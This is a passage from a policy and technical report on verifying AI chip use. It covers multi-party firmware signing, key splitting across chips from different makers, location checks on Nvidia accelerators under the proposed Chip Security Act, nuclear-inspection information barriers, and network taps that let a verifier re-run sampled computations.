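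A second algorithm helps only if it does not fail along with the first. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so Estonia's solution would not protect against that threat. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates. Several of the leading candidates rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

One of them, ML-DSA, is already a US standard. Somebody could still find a better attack on lattice problems, so it would be unwise to build a chiplet that can check only lattice signatures when it may spend ten years in a data centre. SLH-DSA, another US standard, relies on hash functions instead and could serve as the second algorithm.

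### Who signs the updates

On most devices the manufacturer alone signs firmware, as Nvidia does for its accelerators. Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer could abuse this authority. Petrie and Aarne would instead require signatures from any $k$ of $n$ parties.

The chip stores a list of $n$ public keys, one for each party. When an update arrives, the chip computes its hash and checks each attached signature against the list. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, counts each party only once, and installs the update once it finds $k$ valid signatures.

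With $n$ parties, it takes $k$ to approve an update and $n-k+1$ to block one. If there are five parties and $k=3$, any three can force through a malicious update or block a repair. Raising $k$ to 4 means a malicious update needs four parties, but then just two can block a repair. Petrie and Aarne would vary the threshold, requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within an agreed range.

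An update could also change the list of approvers. Without a higher threshold for such changes, a group that gathered $k$ signatures just once could remove everyone else permanently. The designer could write some rules into permanent memory to prevent this, but then nobody could correct a mistake in them.

The operator might also decline to install an approved update. If the chiplet only signs reports, the verifier can see which firmware version signed each one and reject reports from old versions. If the chiplet also has to enforce a rule, Petrie and Aarne would put a minimum version number in each operating licence, so that an accelerator with older firmware eventually stops working. To protect owners from a rival that withholds licences, they consider a basic version that nobody can revoke and runs the accelerator at reduced speed. Any flaws in that version would be permanent unless the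 owners agreed to fix them.

A ROCA-like flaw would cause two further problems. First, each party would want to examine the repair before signing it, and would learn about the weakness while the chips were still vulnerable. Second, if all five parties kept their signing keys in devices with the same faulty library, an attacker could work out three of the keys and approve an update without any party's consent.

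### Splitting a key among chips from different makers

Petr Svenda and Dusan Klinec, two of the researchers who discovered ROCA, also worked on Myst, a design that assumes some chips are bad. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes how several chips from different makers each hold part of one key, and no chip ever holds all of it.

In a three-chip setup, each chip generates a random secret, $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$. The private key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody calculates. Each chip also derives a public value from its secret, and these values add up to the public key. Before revealing its public value, each chip must send the others a hash of it. Otherwise a malicious chip could wait for the other two values and then choose its own so that the attacker knew the final private key.

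To sign a message, each chip returns

$$\sigma_i = r_i - x_i e$$

where $r_i$ is a secret number that the chip uses only once and $e$ is a hash that depends on the message. The computer that requested the signature adds the three results:

$$\sigma = (r_1+r_2+r_3) - (x_1+x_2+x_3)e$$

This is the same signature that a single chip holding the whole key would have produced, so a verifier can check it in the usual way with one public key. If one chip is uncompromised, the other two cannot calculate the private key or forge a signature, even if they work together and control the computer that sends the requests.

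Myst's prototype was a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips, arranged in 40 groups of three. Together, the groups could perform 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. One signature took about half a second, and the time hardly changed as Mavroudis and colleagues enlarged a group from two chips to ten, because the chips work in parallel. Only key generation became noticeably slower, by about 90 milliseconds for each extra chip.

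A group of three can therefore sign nearly two reports a second, which is more than enough for a compliance chiplet that reports once a minute. The technique would not help with the heavier work of reading or encrypting an accelerator's memory traffic.

Extra chips would also make the package more expensive. In the earlier invented example, where each added chiplet ruins 1 per cent of packages worth $10,000 each, three chiplets would add about $306 to the cost of each surviving package, compared with $101 for one. The manufacturer could avoid most of this cost by putting one chip in the package and the other two on the circuit board.

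Myst would appeal to rival states mainly because they need not agree on a chip they all trust. Each state could supply one chip and would need to trust only its own. But Myst protects only the key and doesn't ensure that what the chips sign is true. If all three receive the operation count from the same faulty counter, they will produce a valid signature on a false number. To prevent this, each chip would need its own way to check the count and would have to sign only if the figures matched.

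Mavroudis and colleagues also assume that the software on the chips is sound and that somebody trustworthy loads it. A mistake in a program that all the chips share would defeat them all at once.

### Voting among three processors

Petrie and Aarne suggest a different way to use several makers. Three guarantee processors would run the same instructions and compare the results, and the device would act on any result that two of them agreed on.

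Suppose an attacker has compromised each processor independently with probability $p$. The attacker controls the vote with any two processors or with all three, so the chance of failure is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 = 3p^2-2p^3$$

If $p=0.1$, this is 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single processor. Myst's key is exposed only if all three chips are bad, which has a probability of $p^3$, or 0.1 per cent.

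Voting looks worse by this measure, but it does better when a chip fails or does not respond. One bad chip can stop a Myst group, and the chance that at least one of three is bad is $1-0.9^3$, or 27.1 per cent. The table gives the chance that compromised chips could cause each kind of harm at $p=0.1$.

| Arrangement | Approve a false report | Leak the signing key | Stop the device |
|---|---|---|---|
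| One chip | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three processors with a copy of the same key, two votes needed | 2.8% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Key split so that any two shares suffice | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Myst, with all three shares needed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 27.1% |

These figures assume that honest chips check each report before approving it. The voting processors should not hold copies of the same key, since any one of them could leak it. If each had its own key, the verifier could ask for two signatures.

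Mavroudis and colleagues chose the arrangement that needs all three shares because a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks secrets. This arrangement is reasonable for verification, since the operator can replace the chip and resume reporting, but it would be dangerous if the accelerator could not run without the group's approval. Petrie and Aarne note that using several suppliers may increase the risk that a single compromised processor sabotages the accelerator. At $p=0.1$, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises from 27.1 per cent with three suppliers to 41 per cent with five.

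Spare groups would not solve this if they came from the same suppliers. Ordinary faults tend to affect only some groups, but, as Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge, a supplier that had built a kill switch into its chips could stop every group at once.

### When different makers share a supplier

The calculations above are also valid only if the chips' risks are independent, which is difficult to establish. Three chip companies may use the same foundry or design software, or license the same random-number generator. If one foundry made all three chips and had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, that alone would raise the risk of losing Myst's key from 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

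Even a small shared risk dominates the result. Suppose each maker still has a 10 per cent chance of its own failure, and there is also a 1 per cent chance that something they all use is compromised. Myst's failure rate becomes

$$0.01 + 0.99\times0.001 \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 per cent, about 11 times higher than before. For voting it rises only from 2.8 to 3.8 per cent. Using ten chips instead of three would leave Myst's rate at 1 per cent, because the extra chips do nothing about the shared part. All these probabilities are illustrative, and Mavroudis and colleagues say there is no accepted way to estimate them.

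ROCA shows why a buyer should look beyond the brand name. Many of the affected keys on public email-encryption servers apparently came from the YubiKey 4, a login device made by Yubico with an Infineon chip. Someone who bought a YubiKey, an identity card and a laptop from three companies could have received the same faulty library in all three. The parties to an agreement would need to trace each chip to its foundry, design software and licensed blocks. Mavroudis and colleagues concede that if a single company designs all the chips, Myst protects only against attacks during fabrication.

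### What open designs can settle

The openness that Nemec and colleagues recommend would have let outsiders read Infineon's method for choosing primes, and someone might have noticed the fixed value sooner. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for roots of trust. OpenTitan, a project run by the non-profit company lowRISC with Google and other partners, publishes the design of a complete security chip. In February 2025 Google announced that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun producing OpenTitan chips, which Google planned to use in Chromebooks. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a smaller block that a designer builds into a larger processor or accelerator.

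If the design is published, each party can read the rules for start-up, key generation and updates, and compile its own copy of the firmware to find the hash that the chip should report. But publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will find its mistakes. In 2006, a change to the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, limited it to generating a small number of different keys, and nobody reported this publicly until 2008.

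A published design is also weak evidence of what is in a particular chip, since the manufacturer or the foundry can depart from it. The public files may leave out analogue circuits and memory that the manufacturer supplies, including the source of electrical noise for the random-number generator. Inspectors who find the published circuits in sample chips would still have to rule out the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about. Decoys are a particular concern with a block like Caliptra, because the designer of the surrounding accelerator decides what the block is connected to.

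If every maker adopted the same open design, that design would also become a shared risk. Splitting a key across three OpenTitan chips from different foundries could protect it against one corrupt foundry, but a mistake in the published key generator would be in all three chips. Combining one OpenTitan chip with two unrelated designs would better protect the key against such a mistake, but the parties would then have three designs to review.

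## Nvidia, the H20 and chip location checks: dependence on one designer

A compliance chiplet will have to work with an accelerator, whoever makes the chiplet, and Nvidia designs most leading accelerators. In 2025 US officials and members of Congress proposed a control for Nvidia's exports that is much simpler than a chiplet, a check on which country each accelerator is in. Before anyone had deployed the check, China accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips. The dispute gives some idea of how rival states react when an accelerator's designer also runs the controls on it.

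### How a location check works

The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions by buying through other countries. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the accelerators legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Shipments range from a handful of accelerators to as many as 10,000.

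In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for location tracking. Representative Bill Foster, one of its supporters, had earlier planned rules that would also stop accelerators from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks.

The leading proposal uses a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the accelerator a random number over the internet, the accelerator signs it with a private key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the accelerator can be no farther from the server than

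$$d_{\max}=\frac{ct}{2}$$

where $t$ is the time for the round trip and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. An accelerator that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen.

A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot speed it up. But a slow answer proves little, because network congestion can cause the same delay, so the servers have to be near the data centres. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Its researchers think the firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out.

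Someone who extracted an accelerator's private key could answer location checks from a computer in Malaysia while the accelerator ran in China. A smuggler could also disconnect the accelerator, and the regulator would then know it was missing but not where it had gone. A correct location also doesn't show who is using the accelerator. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, a gap that the US Commerce Department addressed with a separate rule in November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A compliance chiplet would also have to report what the accelerator was doing, which would require far more help from the designer.

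### China's allegation and Nvidia's reply

Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to meet US export rules. The US government blocked its sale in spring 2025 and allowed it again that summer. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the H20 and a similar AMD chip in exchange for export licences.

At the end of July, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss US plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China alleged that Nvidia's chips contained technology for "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown", as quoted in heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. A reader's comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of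 Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the claim as coming from unnamed "US AI experts". Another reader asked how an accelerator could receive a shutdown command when other parts of the computer handle the network.

The tracking claim has some basis. Nvidia says its accelerators can already collect the data needed for a location check, and Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documents describe a suitable key inside the processors. An accelerator with these features could support a location check after an update, but no public evidence shows that the H20 secretly reported its position or that anyone could shut it down remotely. American policy researchers had openly discussed location tracking and remote shutdown as proposals, and the Chinese authorities may have treated these as descriptions of existing chips.

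Nvidia replied in early August that its accelerators contained "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware", and that a kill switch would be "an open invitation to disaster". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) adds that Nvidia opposed any future requirement for switches that could disable exported chips without the user's consent. The company cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The chip gave officials a way to read users' messages, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also rejected comparisons with software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it.

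This is a good argument against a secret or permanent kill switch, since anyone who stole its codes could stop accelerators in hospitals or banks as easily as smuggled ones. It is much weaker against location checks, which need neither a kill switch nor a hidden way into the chip. A compliance chiplet that can stop its accelerator is closer to what Nvidia condemned, although the accelerator's owner would know about it.

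Later reports gave Beijing another reason for suspicion. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. If that is true, the US government could track those shipments without Nvidia's help, but this would be unlikely to reassure a Chinese buyer.

#### What buyers did

It is hard to tell how much the allegation reduced sales. In August 2025, according to press reports, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Nvidia then reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. Its finance chief said large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. China was also promoting its own chipmakers, and US policy on the H20 had reversed twice within a few months, so companies had other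 reasons not to buy the chip.

By December 2026, Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It had also stopped selling the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 and which the US government still allowed into China case by case. Even so, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter, Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

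Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei or Cambricon, but in 2025 Transformer described Chinese accelerators as far behind Nvidia's in quality and scale. Smuggling also continued after Beijing's warning, so at least some Chinese buyers evidently still wanted Nvidia's chips enough to buy them illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, but in December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

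### The Chip Security Act in the defence bill

The Act made slow progress until 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, as its sponsor, Huizenga, announced in *UNANIMOUS*. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China objected, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, approved it on 3 December. The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House could vote within days, but the measure was not yet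 law.

Huizenga offered a detailed version in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Details may differ in the final law, since negotiators softened a companion measure on chipmaking equipment. Under the June version, the Commerce Department would require every exported data-centre accelerator to have a "chip security mechanism" that reveals whether someone has diverted it to a forbidden country. Besides on-site audits, the department could accept location pings or a reliable company's written assurance that all its accelerators were accounted for. An American cloud company could therefore vouch for its own accelerators abroad, as long as it kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal.

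| Step in the June version | Deadline | If enacted on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Exported accelerators must have a mechanism | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Commerce first assesses stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms after that assessment | Up to 2 more years | By the end of 2030 |

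The original bill allowed 180 days. Some critics called that unrealistic because major chip design changes usually take two to three years. The June version avoids this problem because it doesn't require physical hardware changes for location checks. It also places no duties on a foundry that only manufactures another company's design. Responsibility would fall mainly on designers, exporters and the companies that hold the accelerators.

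The June version says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or any other feature that might limit an accelerator's functions. The clause is a concession to Nvidia's argument, but it does not forbid the department from requiring such a feature under another power. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced accelerators. A foreign buyer who fears that location checks will lead to remote control can point to that plan.

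The law's effect would also depend on the mechanism chosen. Rehman criticises the option of "periodic" audits because they need not be random, so a company that knew the dates could arrange its accelerators to pass. The department could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and enough foreign accelerators were available without them. The government might therefore drop the requirements if many buyers moved to other suppliers.

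In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also finds that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. That finding covers the duty to provide information but leaves out the cost of building and running the mechanisms, because US law does not treat the conditions of an export licence as a mandate.

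### Whether Nvidia could comply

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a full technical review before it passed a law. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review in a November 2026 interview, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that they could implement the measures. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster supports the bill and has no written record of the exchange, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, also quotes Nvidia as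 calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop".

Nvidia's products are better evidence than these remembered conversations. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country an accelerator was in. The software, which customers could choose whether to install, used the accelerator's confidential-computing features and signal travel times. Nvidia called it Fleet Intelligence and offered it mainly for monitoring the performance of large numbers of accelerators.

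On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. They must use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also said it would appoint a chief compliance officer from outside the company.

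The new rule makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible, but the association's word "untested" is still fair for how well they would work against determined smugglers. Nvidia has published no results on how often the tool gives false alarms, or how it performs when an accelerator's owner tries to deceive it. Fleet Intelligence also relies on the same confidential-computing technology that Chuang and colleagues attacked, although their method of presenting a report from a different accelerator should fail if the server requires a specific identity.

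*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the United States could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET also finds significant shortcomings that limit their value, and thinks the debate has paid too little attention to these shortcomings.

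CSET compared the methods by their accuracy, security, repeatability and how well an outsider could verify the results. It recommends a central system of pings, followed by physical inspections of suspicious cases. Inspections alone would become more expensive as the number of accelerators grew. CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first and have the government consider a single approach after a trial period. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

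### What the designer controls

Nvidia's most important power is its control over firmware signing, so nobody else can add a location check or a workload counter to the accelerators already in data centres. An owner can refuse an update, but then misses any security fixes it contains.

A separate compliance chiplet would reduce this dependence but not end it. Its makers would need documentation on how to read the accelerator's counters, how the accelerator arranges data in memory and how its confidential mode recognises other devices. Without this documentation, the chiplet might receive the traffic but be unable to interpret it. Nvidia could also change these interfaces in its next generation of accelerators for ordinary engineering reasons, and a chiplet or third-party retrofit made for the old ones might stop working. A treaty that relied on independent chiplets would therefore need to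 oblige designers to supply the documentation early and give notice of changes.

The designer also decides when to introduce a control. IAPS estimated in 2025 that location checks could be ready in as little as six months, but Nvidia took about a year after privately demonstrating its software to announce the rule for neoclouds. The announcement came three days before a Senate hearing on export controls, which suggests political pressure affected the timing at least as much as engineering did. A verifier without Congress's influence over Nvidia might have waited much longer.

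Nvidia also has to obey the US government. Under the June version of the Act, the Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported accelerator's location and user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in its design or sale. Even if Nvidia's chips have no kill switch, as the company says, it cannot promise that no future law will require one. This possibility matters more to a Chinese operator than whether the H20 of 2025 contained a backdoor.

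### Should the designer run the controls?

Speed and coverage are the best reasons to give the job to the designer. Nvidia already has keys in its accelerators and a way to update them, while an independent guarantee processor would take years to develop and could not easily be added to accelerators already in use. Nvidia's engineers also know the hardware best, so they are less likely to introduce a new flaw or slow the accelerator down. The 500 landmark servers would cost an estimated $12.5 million a year, about half a per cent of what Nvidia earned from its reduced business in China in a single quarter. If a government wants useful checks before the end of 2027, only Nvidia can provide them.

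The argument against relying on Nvidia for location checks is that rival states may not believe the results. A rival state cannot inspect Nvidia's private keys, and even a careful examination of one firmware version would not cover the next. China objected when location checks were only a proposal, and Nvidia's denial did not settle the matter. Nvidia also has a financial interest in reporting few problems, since a missing accelerator may mean losing a customer. CSET's third-party servers would help with that conflict of interest, but the US government would certify the third party, so Beijing would have little reason to trust it.

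For export controls, the first argument is stronger. The verifier is the US government, which has legal power over Nvidia and does not need China to accept the evidence. The main cost is lost sales, but other US policies may already cause most of the losses in China. The defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators to China for 18 months, so tracking could not reduce legal Blackwell sales there during that time. The commercial risk is greater in places such as Malaysia, where customers can still buy Nvidia's accelerators but may not want the US government to know where they keep them.

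A treaty would need evidence that both sides accept, and firmware signed by Nvidia alone could not provide it. Nvidia would still have to cooperate, but its role could be limited to supplying documents and supporting an interface, while a group of states approved the firmware and ran the servers. If Chinese companies switch to Huawei in the meantime, the treaty would have to put the same duties on Huawei.

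## Checking without a jointly trusted chip: nuclear inspection equipment and network taps

Arms-control researchers have been trying since the late 1980s to build electronics that two rival states would both trust. Under a treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors might need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without learning the warhead's design. So far no device has satisfied both sides. Some AI verification researchers now think it is better to abandon the idea of a jointly trusted chip, and have designed a system in which each side relies only on its own.

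### A machine with a red light and a green light

A warhead gives off radiation that reveals what it is made of and how its parts are arranged. An information barrier is a measuring system that takes in this secret data and shows only whether the object passed. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that the host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that nothing else can leak, even if the machine malfunctions. The inspector must be sure that the host has not hidden a switch inside. Glaser warns in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who builds the machine and controls the room can "design a machine that always gives you a green light".

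The machine can test an object for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or compare it with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A template measurement takes minutes instead of hours and works with a simpler detector. But somebody has to store the template, which is itself a secret.

### Choosing at random between identical copies

Each side wants to be the last to handle the machine before the inspection, in case the other has tampered with it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) suggests a way round this. The two sides design the machine together, and the host checks and approves several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random to use and another to take home, where they can dismantle it. Both sides seal any others, which become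 spares.

The host has approved every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the inspectors use, and it cannot know in advance which one they will take home to dismantle. Suppose the host has rigged two of five copies. There is a 30 per cent chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home a clean one, and a 40 per cent chance that they take home a rigged one. Rigging a different number would not improve the host's 30 per cent chance of cheating undetected. If the inspectors took home three copies instead of one, the host's best chance would fall to 20 per cent. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise a rigged copy when they dismantled it. The method does not protect against a flaw in the design that all the copies share.

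MacArthur and colleagues also rule out "black boxes" from either side and any use of secret keys. A compliance chiplet would break the second rule, because it signs with a private key. The researchers warn that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, since someone has to guard every copy from the moment the host approves it.

### What Britain and Norway found

In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began developing an information barrier together. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes how each country built a prototype from the shared design. Each prototype showed a green or red light and then deleted its data. Before an inspection, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the removed one. After use, they could still examine every module except the one that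 had processed the secret data.

In June 2009 the two countries tried out the prototypes in a mock dismantlement in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power while British inspectors followed a "bomb" containing radioactive cobalt. The barrier gave the right answer all four times the inspectors used it. This showed that the measurement worked, but it did little to test whether the equipment could be trusted, because the host supplied everything in the secure area and nobody checked it for tampering.

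The inspectors also could not prove that the object had been a real weapon of the declared type to begin with, a difficulty the two countries call the initialization problem. A compliance chiplet has a similar weakness unless the manufacturer has securely paired the chiplet with its accelerator.

An exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010 went less smoothly. This time Norway inspected, and the British hosts put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors received no plans of the building and could not work out how someone might smuggle material out of it. They were also unsure whether the host could fake the radiation measurement, and left without a suitable inspection strategy. A UK government presentation (2012) records that the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment,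 but agreed to random selection.

The two countries tested the barrier on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and improved it afterwards. In 2015 they still described it as a research tool. They had found that checking equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guarding it was elaborate and time-consuming.

Nuclear arms control has mostly managed without such machines. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined three types of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each type. American and Russian inspectors mostly made simple measurements, and relied on satellites and declarations for much of the rest. This record is encouraging for verification in general, but it is little evidence of whether rivals could share a chip that reads secrets.

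### Processors too old to have been sabotaged

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer made in the early 1980s. They wanted a processor that nobody would have thought of sabotaging, and the Apple IIe's MOS 6502 was designed in the 1970s. To rig it, someone would have had to plant a flaw about four decades earlier that would defeat software nobody had yet written, and the flaw would have had to go unnoticed ever since.

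The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Independent projects have photographed the 6502, worked out its entire circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that any other microprocessor is better understood at the transistor level.

Their machine records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. It then compares the counts with the template by calculating

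$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(M_i-T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

where $M_i$ is the measured count in range $i$ and $T_i$ is the template's count. A large result means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. The results for the two objects were clearly separate. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

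The experiment used weak laboratory sources, so it does not show how well the machine would recognise a warhead. The machine also has some new parts, because Kütt and Glaser had to design two circuit cards for it, one of which contains a commercial high-voltage module. The 6502 is still in production, so inspectors would have to confirm that a particular chip was old or matched the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser suggest doing this with high-resolution X-ray microscopy.

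The 6502's main limit for AI verification is its speed. It typically runs at one million clock cycles a second, while a common data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, so about 12,500 bytes would arrive during each cycle. The processor could not hash that traffic, let alone check an AI model's calculations. It might still be useful for a small final task, such as comparing the results from several faster computers.

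### Recording the traffic and re-running a sample

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. It instead proposes recording the traffic that enters and leaves a group of accelerators, then re-running a random sample of the work. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group.

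Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot running on a group of a few hundred accelerators. Every link between the group and the outside has a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The verifier's equipment hashes the question, the answer and everything else on the link, and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, along with a log of the work it represents. If the operator later changes its account of what was sent, that account will no longer match the hashes the verifier holds.

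Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator takes the matching data to an isolated room in its own data centre. The room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and looks for violations. The clusters release results from the room only if they agree, and then release as little as possible, such as the hashes of any suspicious data.

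About 3,000 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand, by the sampling formula used earlier for altered devices. Re-running a calculation destroys nothing, unlike opening a chip, so the verifier can keep checking for as long as the operator has the records.

#### How each side watches the other's equipment

The operator would be letting the verifier's device read its confidential traffic, so it needs to know exactly what the device sends out. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of that output. The simplest type is made of glass fibres fused together so that light from one divides between them. It contains no circuits, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The operator calculates the hashes itself and compares them with the copy, so it would notice any extra data.

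The verifier's device could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and retransmits it at times the device cannot control. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes arrived unchanged.

Some fields in network packets also need random values, and whoever chose those values could hide a message in them. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, much as Myst's chips do when they create a key. The equipment then combines the two numbers so that neither side controls the result.

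The isolated room needs powerful accelerators, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted device give an ordinary accelerator the inputs to a calculation but not the answer the operator claimed. The trusted device then compares the accelerator's answer with the operator's. A corrupted accelerator could still return a wrong answer, but it could not fake a match without access to the operator's answer.

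This works only if the calculations are exactly repeatable. Small rounding differences can change a model's output, so the operator would have to log details such as the software version and how many requests the accelerator handled together.

In future, a zero-knowledge proof might replace the isolated room. This cryptographic method would let the operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that such proofs do not rely on trusted hardware but need a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take 100 such accelerators nearly seven hours. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, and reproducing an accelerator's exact rounding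 inside them is still an unsolved problem.

### How much of the supply-chain problem this removes

Cankaya and colleagues say their design "sidesteps" the supply-chain problems that make a jointly trusted chip difficult. Much of that is true. The verifier does not rely on the accelerator's reports, so a trojan that falsified them would achieve nothing. A trojan in the verifier's tap would have trouble sending secrets past the operator's splitter. Nvidia would not have to sign new firmware, and nobody would have to add a die to a sealed package.

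A verifier that buys and runs its own device could also have it made in a factory it trusts and keep its functions to a minimum. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. They see an advantage in external taps and sensors because designers can optimise them for security and fit them to existing machines. In an earlier note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests that a tap could be simple enough to inspect physically if it only collected evidence and left the analysis to other machines.

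However, each side still has to secure its own chips. Cankaya would have each side distrust any processor that it did not make and assemble domestically, which would be a problem for a country without a suitable foundry. Even a simple tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn pulses of light into data. Cankaya acknowledges that securing such a part well enough for even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's aim of deploying the system within weeks or months.

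The three clusters in the isolated room also need different hardware and software, for the same reason that Myst's chips need different makers.

### What an operator could still hide

The taps sit in the operator's building, where its staff might alter them or run a cable around them. Cankaya therefore treats guards, cameras and random inspections as essential, and seals only as an extra. An operator that interfered with a tap would have to keep it producing believable hashes, because the verifier would notice if they stopped.

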